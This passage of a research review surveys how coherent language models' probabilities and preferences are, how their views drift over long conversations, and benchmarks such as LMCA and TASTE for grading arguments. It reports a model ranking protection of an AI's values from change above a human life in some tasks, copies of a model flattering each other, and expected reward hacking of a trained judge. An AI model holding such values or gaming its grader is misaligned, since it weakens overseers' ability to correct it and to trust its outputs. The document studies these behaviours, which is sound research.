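Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a bettor can construct one exactly when the stated probabilities are incoherent. We can check for a Dutch book without knowing the outcome, so the test is suitable for questions about aliens.

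*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar of tickets. In the example, $200 of tickets guarantee a $10 profit, so the score is 0.05. The score also equals the size of the smallest correction that would make the forecasts coherent. Here, moving both probabilities by 5 percentage points, to 25%, would make them coherent.

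Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for probabilities about future stock returns and collected 365,100 answers. Average scores ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, but a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still inaccurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

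A model's answers can be stable but incoherent. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so randomness explains little of its incoherence. Asking it about all 14 related events in one prompt removed nearly all of the incoherence. Irrelevant remarks, such as the user mentioning that their phone battery was at 70%, increased it, and the worst remark raised it about tenfold. A model would therefore probably avoid the mistake about hostile aliens if it saw both questions together, so asking them in separate conversations is a better way to find such mistakes.

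*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses three simple Dutch-book checks, which are easy to adapt:

- Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. "We live in a simulation" and "the universe we observe is a simulation" are close to this, if the model treats them as equivalent.
- A narrower event should never be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The forecasts about hostile aliens fail this check.
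- The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%.

### Do models have consistent preferences?

A decision about distant civilisations depends on values as well as probabilities, and researchers disagree about how consistent models' values are. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that they are consistent. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models had to pick one outcome from each pair, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

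One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a painting, and a painting to a kayak. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three options. The largest models did so in less than 1%. A single scale of utilities also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In tests on two versions of GPT-4o, the utilities hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions, relabelled the options or inserted long software logs before the questions.

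Wang and colleagues, who made each of 20 models start the task it picked, also found that cycles became rarer as models became more capable. Models can therefore choose consistently even when the choice isn't hypothetical.

Mazeika and colleagues inferred some alarming values, including that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether this came from forcing the model to choose. GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair of countries when that was one of five possible answers. A ranking of countries appeared when they removed that option.

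Mazeika and colleagues had recognised that a forced choice can hide indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A regardless of which one was labelled A. At $10,000 it always took the money, and at $1,000 it always took the car. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, which correctly represents complete indifference. But a slight preference remains after averaging, and the method for calculating exchange rates can make it look enormous, because the method assumes that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. If saving ten times as many lives adds only half a point of utility, a half-point gap between two countries becomes an exchange rate of ten to one.

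The neutral answer may not be the model's real view either. Developers have good reason to train models to say that all lives matter equally, and a model might say so without acting on it. But a ranking that disappears when the model is allowed to decline is poor evidence of a strong preference. The same doubt applies to the answers about cosmic norms, because those scenarios required models to name a first and last choice.

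The task in which a question comes up can affect a model's answer more than the question's wording. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, asking some questions alone and others as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one test of how a Llama model ranked countries, changing the task produced a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, rewording the question in 10%, and changing the randomness of the model's answers in 5%.

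The models' broad priorities were similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their rankings of 50 outcomes. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically varied by a factor of about 2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models to the choice of task. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three tasks.

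A model's answers to a plain question, without any task, don't reveal truer values than its answers during a task. In the tests of trade-offs, the plain question was the second most unusual setting, after Reddit. This is a problem for the cosmic scenarios because a model's baseline could change if the same dilemma came up while it was drafting a policy memo. Repeating the original prompt more times would reduce sampling error but wouldn't reveal that change.

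### Preferences that don't extend

Even when a model's choices form a neat ranking, that ranking may not hold for slightly different options. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took statements from the earlier study of utilities and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. After checking these "ladders", they kept 100 and had models choose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. As a statement becomes more attractive, a model should choose it over a given alternative at least as often.

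Across 16 model set-ups, only 59.5% of the ladders passed, counting each comparison with an alternative separately. The models could still tell which version was better. When they compared two versions directly, they picked the more attractive one 97% of the time.

A single dip fails a whole ladder, so the pass rate makes the models look more erratic than they were. If each of the six steps had an independent 92% chance of not going down, about 60% of ladders would pass (0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61). Most of the curves rose overall, but the dips make it harder to predict a model's answer to a new case from its answers to nearby ones.

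Ajayi and colleagues found that larger models weren't reliably more coherent, contrary to the trend in the earlier study. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4 passed 58.6% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74.3%. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, especially the smallest, which rose from 25.3% to 58.2%, but it made GLM-4.5 worse.

These studies can be reconciled, since a model can avoid cycles among 500 fixed outcomes and still respond unevenly when one of them improves slightly. Results also vary by topic. In Ajayi and colleagues' tests, models did worst on personal freedom and religion, where they passed around 40% of the time, and best on the survival of life and species. Trhlik and colleagues found that models' rankings were steadiest for events such as nuclear war and least steady for comparisons of animals and of human lives. Models' views on what we owe to simulators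 or unreachable strangers are probably among the less stable ones, since these questions have no agreed answer. A model's preference for avoiding extinction is likely to be much more stable than the share of resources it would give to aliens.

People are inconsistent too. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) argues that designers who replace human judges with a model should ask whether the model is less consistent than those judges. Making that comparison for cosmic-scale questions would require giving people the same scenarios with the same changes of wording.

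### Drift in conversation

The conversations recorded for *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* show several ways that a model's position can change, or fail to change, over many turns.

In one conversation, two copies of Claude Opus 3 discussed Bostrom's paper for 40 turns. They began with a sober analysis, but their language became grander after about turn 6. From turn 19 to turn 32, they mostly praised each other's insights in longer, more flowery sentences. At turn 33, one copy rejected this style, and the model itself described the earlier passages as "rhetorically inflated". By turn 35, they were discussing technical theories of consciousness. A researcher who stopped reading at turn 30 might have concluded that Opus 3 had adopted mystical beliefs, though neither copy had offered new evidence for a cosmic host.

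In the debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the copy defending the host gave in to the critic and never returned to its original position. Both copies came to treat human oversight as non-negotiable and to distrust deference to any outside authority. The researcher sees this as a pull towards the model's safety training.

Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake when it refused to accept quotations from its own constitution. The text put the chance of a cosmic host at roughly 10%, but Gemini insisted that it was committed to about 90%, and in one conversation it kept insisting for all ten of its turns. The researcher checked the code for a fault and couldn't rule one out, but found in late March 2026 that the error no longer occurred.

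In the panel without a moderator, the researcher tracked seven topics by counting keywords. Five or six came up early, but most faded. AI governance was the steadiest topic, and decision theory also persisted. The researcher suspects governance lasted because it is closer to what safety training teaches models to discuss. The prompt could also be the cause, since it contained a constitution for an AI, which invites discussion of how to govern one. When a moderator asked questions about the same constitution, the models kept discussing cosmic ideas and maintained their disagreements to the end.

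Larger experiments confirm that conversation can change models' answers. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. They compared the models' answers before and after, as well as their choices in tasks with tools:

| Model and conversation | Stated answers changed | Actions changed |
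|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5, debate** | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| **GPT-5, one-sided persuasion** | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4, debate** | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4, one-sided persuasion** | 27.2% | 37.8% |

A model that chose between two answers by coin toss each time would change half of them, so the 54.7% alone isn't clear evidence of persuasion. The 72.7% is harder to explain by chance. Claude's actions changed more often than its stated answers, so its statements made it seem firmer than it was. In Geng and colleagues' persuasion tests, stated answers tended to change within the first few rounds, while changes in actions built up over the conversation. A short conversation could therefore miss much of the effect on behaviour.

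*Drift No More?* (2025) compared models with a reference model, GPT-4.1, as both followed the same conversation, and found that drift, measured as the gap between them, did not grow without limit. Opus 3's return to technical discussion fits that result, but a model can also settle far from where it began, as Opus 4.1 did.

### When changing one's mind is a merit

*BeliefShift* (2026) distinguishes changes of answer prompted by evidence from those prompted only by conversational pressure, because a model that never changed its answers would be stable but useless as a reasoner.

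We can calculate how far a model should change a probability when it gets new evidence. Suppose it puts the chance of a civilisation within reach at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. It then learns of a signal that is three times as likely if such a civilisation exists than if it doesn't. The odds should rise to 3 to 4, or about 43%. The model is ignoring the signal if it stays at 20% and overreacting if it jumps to 80%. If the user describes the same signal again with more enthusiasm, the answer should stay at 43%.

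A good argument identifies something the model had overlooked. A model that supports helping distant strangers because there are so many of them should become less confident when someone points out that agents who share its values would also have to give something up, but not because the other speaker sounds disappointed. Gemini should have changed its mind as soon as it saw the quotation from its constitution. Whether Opus 4.1 should have changed its mind depends on how good the critic's arguments were, and the fact that it gave in doesn't show that they were good.

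### Building a set of tests

Suppose a model says that it follows EDT and that a civilisation should therefore help distant strangers who reason the way it does. Eight tests would show how far we can rely on that answer. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers preregister their experiments, because choosing tests selectively can support misleading conclusions about a model.

1. Ask many times. With 100 fresh conversations, the measured share of answers in favour of helping should be within about 10 percentage points of the model's true rate. An even split may reflect honest uncertainty. It becomes a failure if the model gives both answers with 95% confidence, because its confidence then tells the user nothing.

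2. Reword and reorder. The researcher should swap the options, change the names, allow "no preference", and put the question inside a news article or a memo. If the answer changes by more than chance would explain, it depends on the presentation. A model that always picks the first option may be indifferent, and the version with a neutral option can check this.

3. Change a number that should matter. In the twin prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, EDT recommends cooperating only if the twin is more than 75% likely to make the same choice. The model should defect at 60% and 70% and cooperate at 80% and 90%. If it always cooperates, it may just like cooperation. If it switches back and forth, it has no consistent threshold. The $1,001 version of Newcomb's problem tests a one-boxer in the same way.

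4. Check what the answer implies elsewhere. A follower of EDT should also take one box when the predictor is reliable and the prize is large. For a question about simulations, the researcher can ask separately about Bostrom's three alternatives. Anyone who accepts his argument believes that at least one is true, so the probabilities must add up to at least 100%. If a model says 30%, 20% and 10%, someone could buy a $100 ticket on each for a total of $60 and collect at least $100. The model must then either revise its figures or reject a premise of the argument.

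5. Argue back, once well and once badly. The good argument might be the one about agents who share the model's values, and the bad one might be a confident claim that experts disagree, at the same length and in the same tone. A model that yields to both is responding to pressure. One that yields to neither may be repeating a fixed opinion. The researcher should also have the model start from the opposite side. If it ends up wherever the other speaker wants both times, it is easily led.

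6. Hold a long conversation. The researcher asks the original question at turns 1, 10 and 40, and runs a conversation of equal length about something unrelated as a comparison. If the unrelated conversation moves the answer just as far, the arguments weren't responsible. A fresh copy of the model can then read the arguments without the rest of the transcript. If it isn't persuaded, the change probably came from the course of the conversation. Anthropic used fresh copies in a similar way to find out how Mythos 5 would read its evidence out of context.

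7. Try a scrambled version of the argument, like the control proposed for the cosmic host constitutions. If it moves the model as much as the real argument does, the model was responding to something other than the reasoning.

8. Give the model a matching choice with real stakes. It could play the twin dilemma against another run of itself, with each point removing ten words from a list that the player must then put in alphabetical order. Wang and colleagues found that many models favour the shorter version of such tedious tasks, so the list may matter to the model, though the researcher should check that first.

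The last test is necessary because researchers should test whether a model's measured preferences affect its behaviour rather than assume they do, as *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) argues. If the model recommends cooperation but defects when the points count, it isn't following its stated theory. If it cooperates, that supports its claim to follow EDT in games against a copy, but not its advice about distant civilisations.

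## How can speculative arguments be graded without known answers?

A model can pass every test of stability and coherence and still reason badly, because a bad argument can be as consistent as a good one. Grading its reasoning therefore requires judging the arguments themselves. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, propose a way to do this for conceptual questions. These questions have no known answer and no accepted method for finding one, but people can make progress on them by debating. They include most of philosophy and most questions about unseen aliens and simulators.

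The proposal relies on the idea that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is good. For example, philosophers still disagree about utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total welfare, but its supporters and opponents can agree that it runs into trouble if total welfare is infinite. They can also agree that this objection is nearly irrelevant to someone who defended utilitarianism only for finite worlds. Objections to a specific text are easier to judge because readers can check what its author has already granted.

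### The LMCA benchmark

Cooper and colleagues used this idea to build LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). It now contains 560 position texts and 1,461 arguments against them, called critiques, on subjects such as decision theory, ethics, politics and AI safety. Experts give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

Here is an invented example about sending messages to other stars:

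- **Position:** Humanity shouldn't send messages to other stars. However unlikely it is that a hostile civilisation would hear us and destroy us, the loss would be total, and no benefit could outweigh that.
- **Critique A:** Silence could also end in total loss, because a friendly civilisation might have warned us of a danger we don't know about. If no benefit can outweigh any chance of total loss, the argument rules out silence too. It needs to show that sending is the more dangerous choice.
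- **Critique B:** An attack is unlikely. Many scientists who search for alien life think so, and nobody has attacked since humans sent their first message in 1962. The position ignores the nuances of this complex issue.

A rater might score the critiques like this:

| Dimension | What it measures | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Centrality** | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1.0 | 0.1 |
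| **Strength** | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| **Correctness** | How much of the critique is true | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| **Clarity** | How precisely a careful reader can tell what it means | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| **Dead weight** | How much of it contributes nothing | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Single issue** | Whether it sticks to one point | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Overall** | How good it is, all things considered | 0.8 | 0.05 |

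The overall score starts from centrality multiplied by strength, which estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. For critique A, the product is 0.8 rather than 1 because the position is easy to repair. Its author could add that an attack is more likely than a friendly warning. Someone who opposes sending messages can therefore accept critique A and look for evidence to support this added claim.

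For critique B the product is only 0.03, although nearly everything in it is true. The position already accounts for the critique's main point, that an attack is unlikely. Appeals to authority get no credit under the rubric, and the lack of an attack so far is weak evidence because our messages have had time to reach only nearby stars. The last sentence adds nothing because it doesn't name any of the nuances.

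Another rater might decide that critique B attacks the central claim, but very badly, and give it a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.03, which results in the same product. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so often that they compare raters only on the product.

### How well the experts agree

To check the ratings, four to six people independently scored about 50 critiques, then spent seven to eight hours discussing their disagreements. They were told not to change a score merely because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues report that nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. Most had arisen because the raters interpreted a text differently or expected different amounts of detail. The raters also largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they disagreed about its conclusion. That agreement directly supports the idea behind the benchmark, though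 it is only one case.

Three disagreements stayed large, including one over a critique of the position that a lack of money doesn't reduce anyone's freedom because only interference by other people can. The critique compared a person born without legs to one whose government removed their legs at birth, and argued that it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Emery Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, while three other raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. The raters disagreed about how intuitive the comparison was. Arguments about simulators and distant copies rely heavily on invented cases like this, so experts may well agree less about them than about most of LMCA.

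### Current scores

According to Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings. The experts' ratings contain some noise, so even an ideal judge would probably score about 85.

Correlation measures whether a model can distinguish better critiques from worse ones, but it doesn't penalise ratings that are consistently too high. A judge that added 0.2 to every expert rating would correlate perfectly with the experts, but it would rate some hopeless objections as having merit.

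The Conceptual Reasoning Index is a weighted average of three tests: LMCA (60%), the DTBench capability questions (20%), and ACCoRD (20%), which tests whether a model's separately stated probabilities and preferences are coherent. The index uses only the 567 of ACCoRD's nearly 14,000 checks that researchers have approved by hand. An ideal reasoner would score about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

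As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, at 73.6 (±2.1). The other two tests can contribute at most 40 points, so the model's LMCA score must be at least 33.6 / 0.6 = 56. Cooper and colleagues report that the best models are still well below the LMCA ceiling. But index scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and they loosely expect models to start reaching that ceiling around August 2027.

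A mistake by an older model, Claude Opus 4, shows what the test requires. One LMCA position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the first premise only reports what she believes, and the moral claim comes in with the second. Three experts gave the critique an overall score between 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 noticed that the first premise describes a belief but still called the critique "excellent" and gave it 0.9.

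### Training a judge

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to teach a smaller open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to rate critiques the way the experts do. The researchers had it answer with a single digit from 0 to 9, without written reasoning, and averaged the possible digits, weighted by the probability it gave each. They split the data five different ways, each time training the model on about 340 rated critiques and testing it on others.

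The test measured how well the model ranked critiques of the same position. If a judge reverses the experts' order for two critiques, its error is the difference between the experts' scores. Otherwise, its error is zero. Reversing critiques A and B from the example would give an error of 0.75. Training reduced the average error in all five divisions and closed about half of the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8.

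Most of the improvement came from recognising poor critiques, which models had often written. These are the results from one division, for critiques that the experts had rated 0.1 or lower:

| Author of the poor critiques | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or higher before training | Rated 0.9 or higher after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models (58 critiques)** | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| **Humans (42 critiques)** | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

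The untrained Qwen may have rated critiques highly for fluent, confident writing rather than good reasoning. The team had also deliberately included some model-written critiques that other AI judges overrated, which could have contributed.

The trained model might simply have learned to distrust the way models write. Model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the experts wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a judge could do fairly well by recognising the author. To test this, the researchers had the critiques rewritten in different words, and the trained model kept its advantage. Mandarin translations gave mixed results, with the trained model doing worse than the original in two of the five divisions. In a follow-up on one division, longer training cut the error further and helped in both languages:

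| Training | Error in English | Error in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| **3 passes through the data** | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| **12 passes** | 0.053 | 0.055 |

These tests rule out the simplest stylistic explanations, but cues such as topic choice or the order of points could survive both rewriting and translation.

A judge that rejects fluent nonsense would be useful for questions about the cosmos, where models can easily write pages of nonsense. But a researcher also needs to tell a decent objection from a decisive one, and there is less evidence that training helped with that. The next step would be to train a model to write arguments that the judge rates highly. The team expects reward hacking to be a major problem, with the model finding ways to get high ratings without reasoning any better.

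### A judge that accepts too much

Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a counterexample. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) had language models do this for 20 concepts, such as friend, game and lying. One copy of a model attacked a simple definition with a counterexample, another copy revised the definition, and the process repeated.

Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. On average, they accepted 32%, while another copy of Opus 4.5 accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 cases where a person and the model disagreed, the person rejected a counterexample that the model had accepted.

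Everyone agreed on some cases, for example that a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying herself refutes the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun". Another proposed counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules, which the current definition didn't count as a game. Four of the five people said it isn't one. Opus 4.5 accepted the counterexample, partly on the grounds that psychologists and game theorists call such play a game. LMCA's rubric would give that reason no credit.

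Opus 4.5 nevertheless agreed with the majority of the human raters on 68% of the counterexamples, while pairs of humans agreed with each other on between 57% and 78%. Its judgements were therefore related to theirs, but it accepted counterexamples much more readily. A correlation between model and human scores can fail to show this difference. A researcher who uses a model to screen objections to the cosmic host argument should first have people rate a sample, to learn which model scores indicate an objection worth taking seriously.

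### Judging research proposals

Deciding how to respond to possible aliens or simulators also involves choosing between plans, and models have done much worse on a test of that skill. For this test, called *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety experiments. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

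At first, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs where a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. On the remaining 92 pairs, other researchers agreed with the chosen answer an estimated 77% of the time.

Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models tested, picking the researchers' favourite in 60% of the 92 pairs. None of the others did clearly better than guessing, including Opus 5, the leader on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Even Fable's result could be luck. The standard error for a guesser on 92 pairs is about 5 percentage points, so if all 19 models had fixed preferences unrelated to the researchers', we would expect the best of them to score about 60%.

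Two other results suggest that Fable has some real ability. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more effort, and it scored 69% on the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different research questions. This implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 pairs with a shared question right. Under the rubric, models were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but Baig and colleagues found that they did so anyway. When the researchers removed the question, models' average accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

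Models probably do worse on TASTE than on LMCA partly because of the task. Baig and colleagues analysed the researchers' discussions and traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave, and 21% to different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality. The researchers also had only 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or 6 minutes per proposal. A commenter on *TASTE* doubts that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

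In some fields, researchers can compare results instead of opinions. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts who attempt the same research tasks under fixed limits on time and computing power. Nobody can observe the results of a policy towards unreachable civilisations, so researchers would have to rely on expert preferences, with the disagreement that TASTE found.

### What a good grade leaves out

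LMCA depends heavily on one person, Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. There are 2,140 ratings, so more than half of the critiques have only one. Most of the other ratings come from her close collaborators, including Oesterheld, who wrote the original case for multiverse-wide cooperation. A philosopher who considers that idea confused might rate critiques of it very differently. The estimated ceiling of 85 doesn't account for such disagreement, because it reflects agreement within the group.

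Rating an objection sometimes also requires taking a side in the underlying dispute, as when a position depends on taking one box in Newcomb's problem and a critique simply argues for taking two. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that other raters might have given different results. A good check would be to have committed defenders of causal decision theory rate the critiques about decision theory. If their ratings matched the existing ones, that would be much stronger evidence that people can agree on how good an argument is while disagreeing about its conclusion.

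Outsiders can't easily check the scores. The dataset is available only on request, and *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that the full rating prompt isn't public. That paper used its own prompt instead, so its scores aren't comparable with the published ones.

A position may also seem strong only because its critics are weak. In the Counterexample Game, Drucker and Mahowald also ran chains of 50 rounds with three older models, and Opus 4.5 judged the results. The definitions stopped becoming more accurate after the second round, though their average length grew from 11 words to 95. Yet the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. The critics seem to have run out of good objections while the definitions still had many faults. Likewise, if a model can't find a good objection to evidential cooperation in large worlds, the reason could be the model's limits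 rather than the strength of the idea.

A partial remedy is to measure how well a model critiques arguments. Cooper and colleagues have one model write a new critique of an LMCA position, then show a second model the rubric and the experts' ratings of existing critiques and ask it to rate the new one. They report that these ratings are fairly accurate. If a model wrote excellent critiques of other positions but found nothing wrong with ECL, that would be better evidence for ECL, but only as reliable as the second model's ratings.

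Reaching a sound conclusion requires grading each critique accurately and then combining the grades correctly. Suppose two critiques each refute half of an argument. If they raise separate problems, the argument keeps a quarter of its force (0.5 × 0.5), but if they make the same point in different words, it keeps half. LMCA rates each critique separately, so a model could grade both perfectly and still combine them wrongly. It could also miss a consideration that none of the critiques raises.

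Cooper and colleagues assume that evaluating arguments helps people reach better conclusions, and point out that people normally use arguments this way. Other researchers have tested a similar assumption by having AI systems debate questions with known answers. Researchers could test graded arguments in the same way, by giving a model critiques on a question whose answer is known but not to the model, with and without the experts' grades, and checking whether the grades make its conclusion more accurate. If the grades didn't help there, we would have little reason to expect them to help with questions about aliens.
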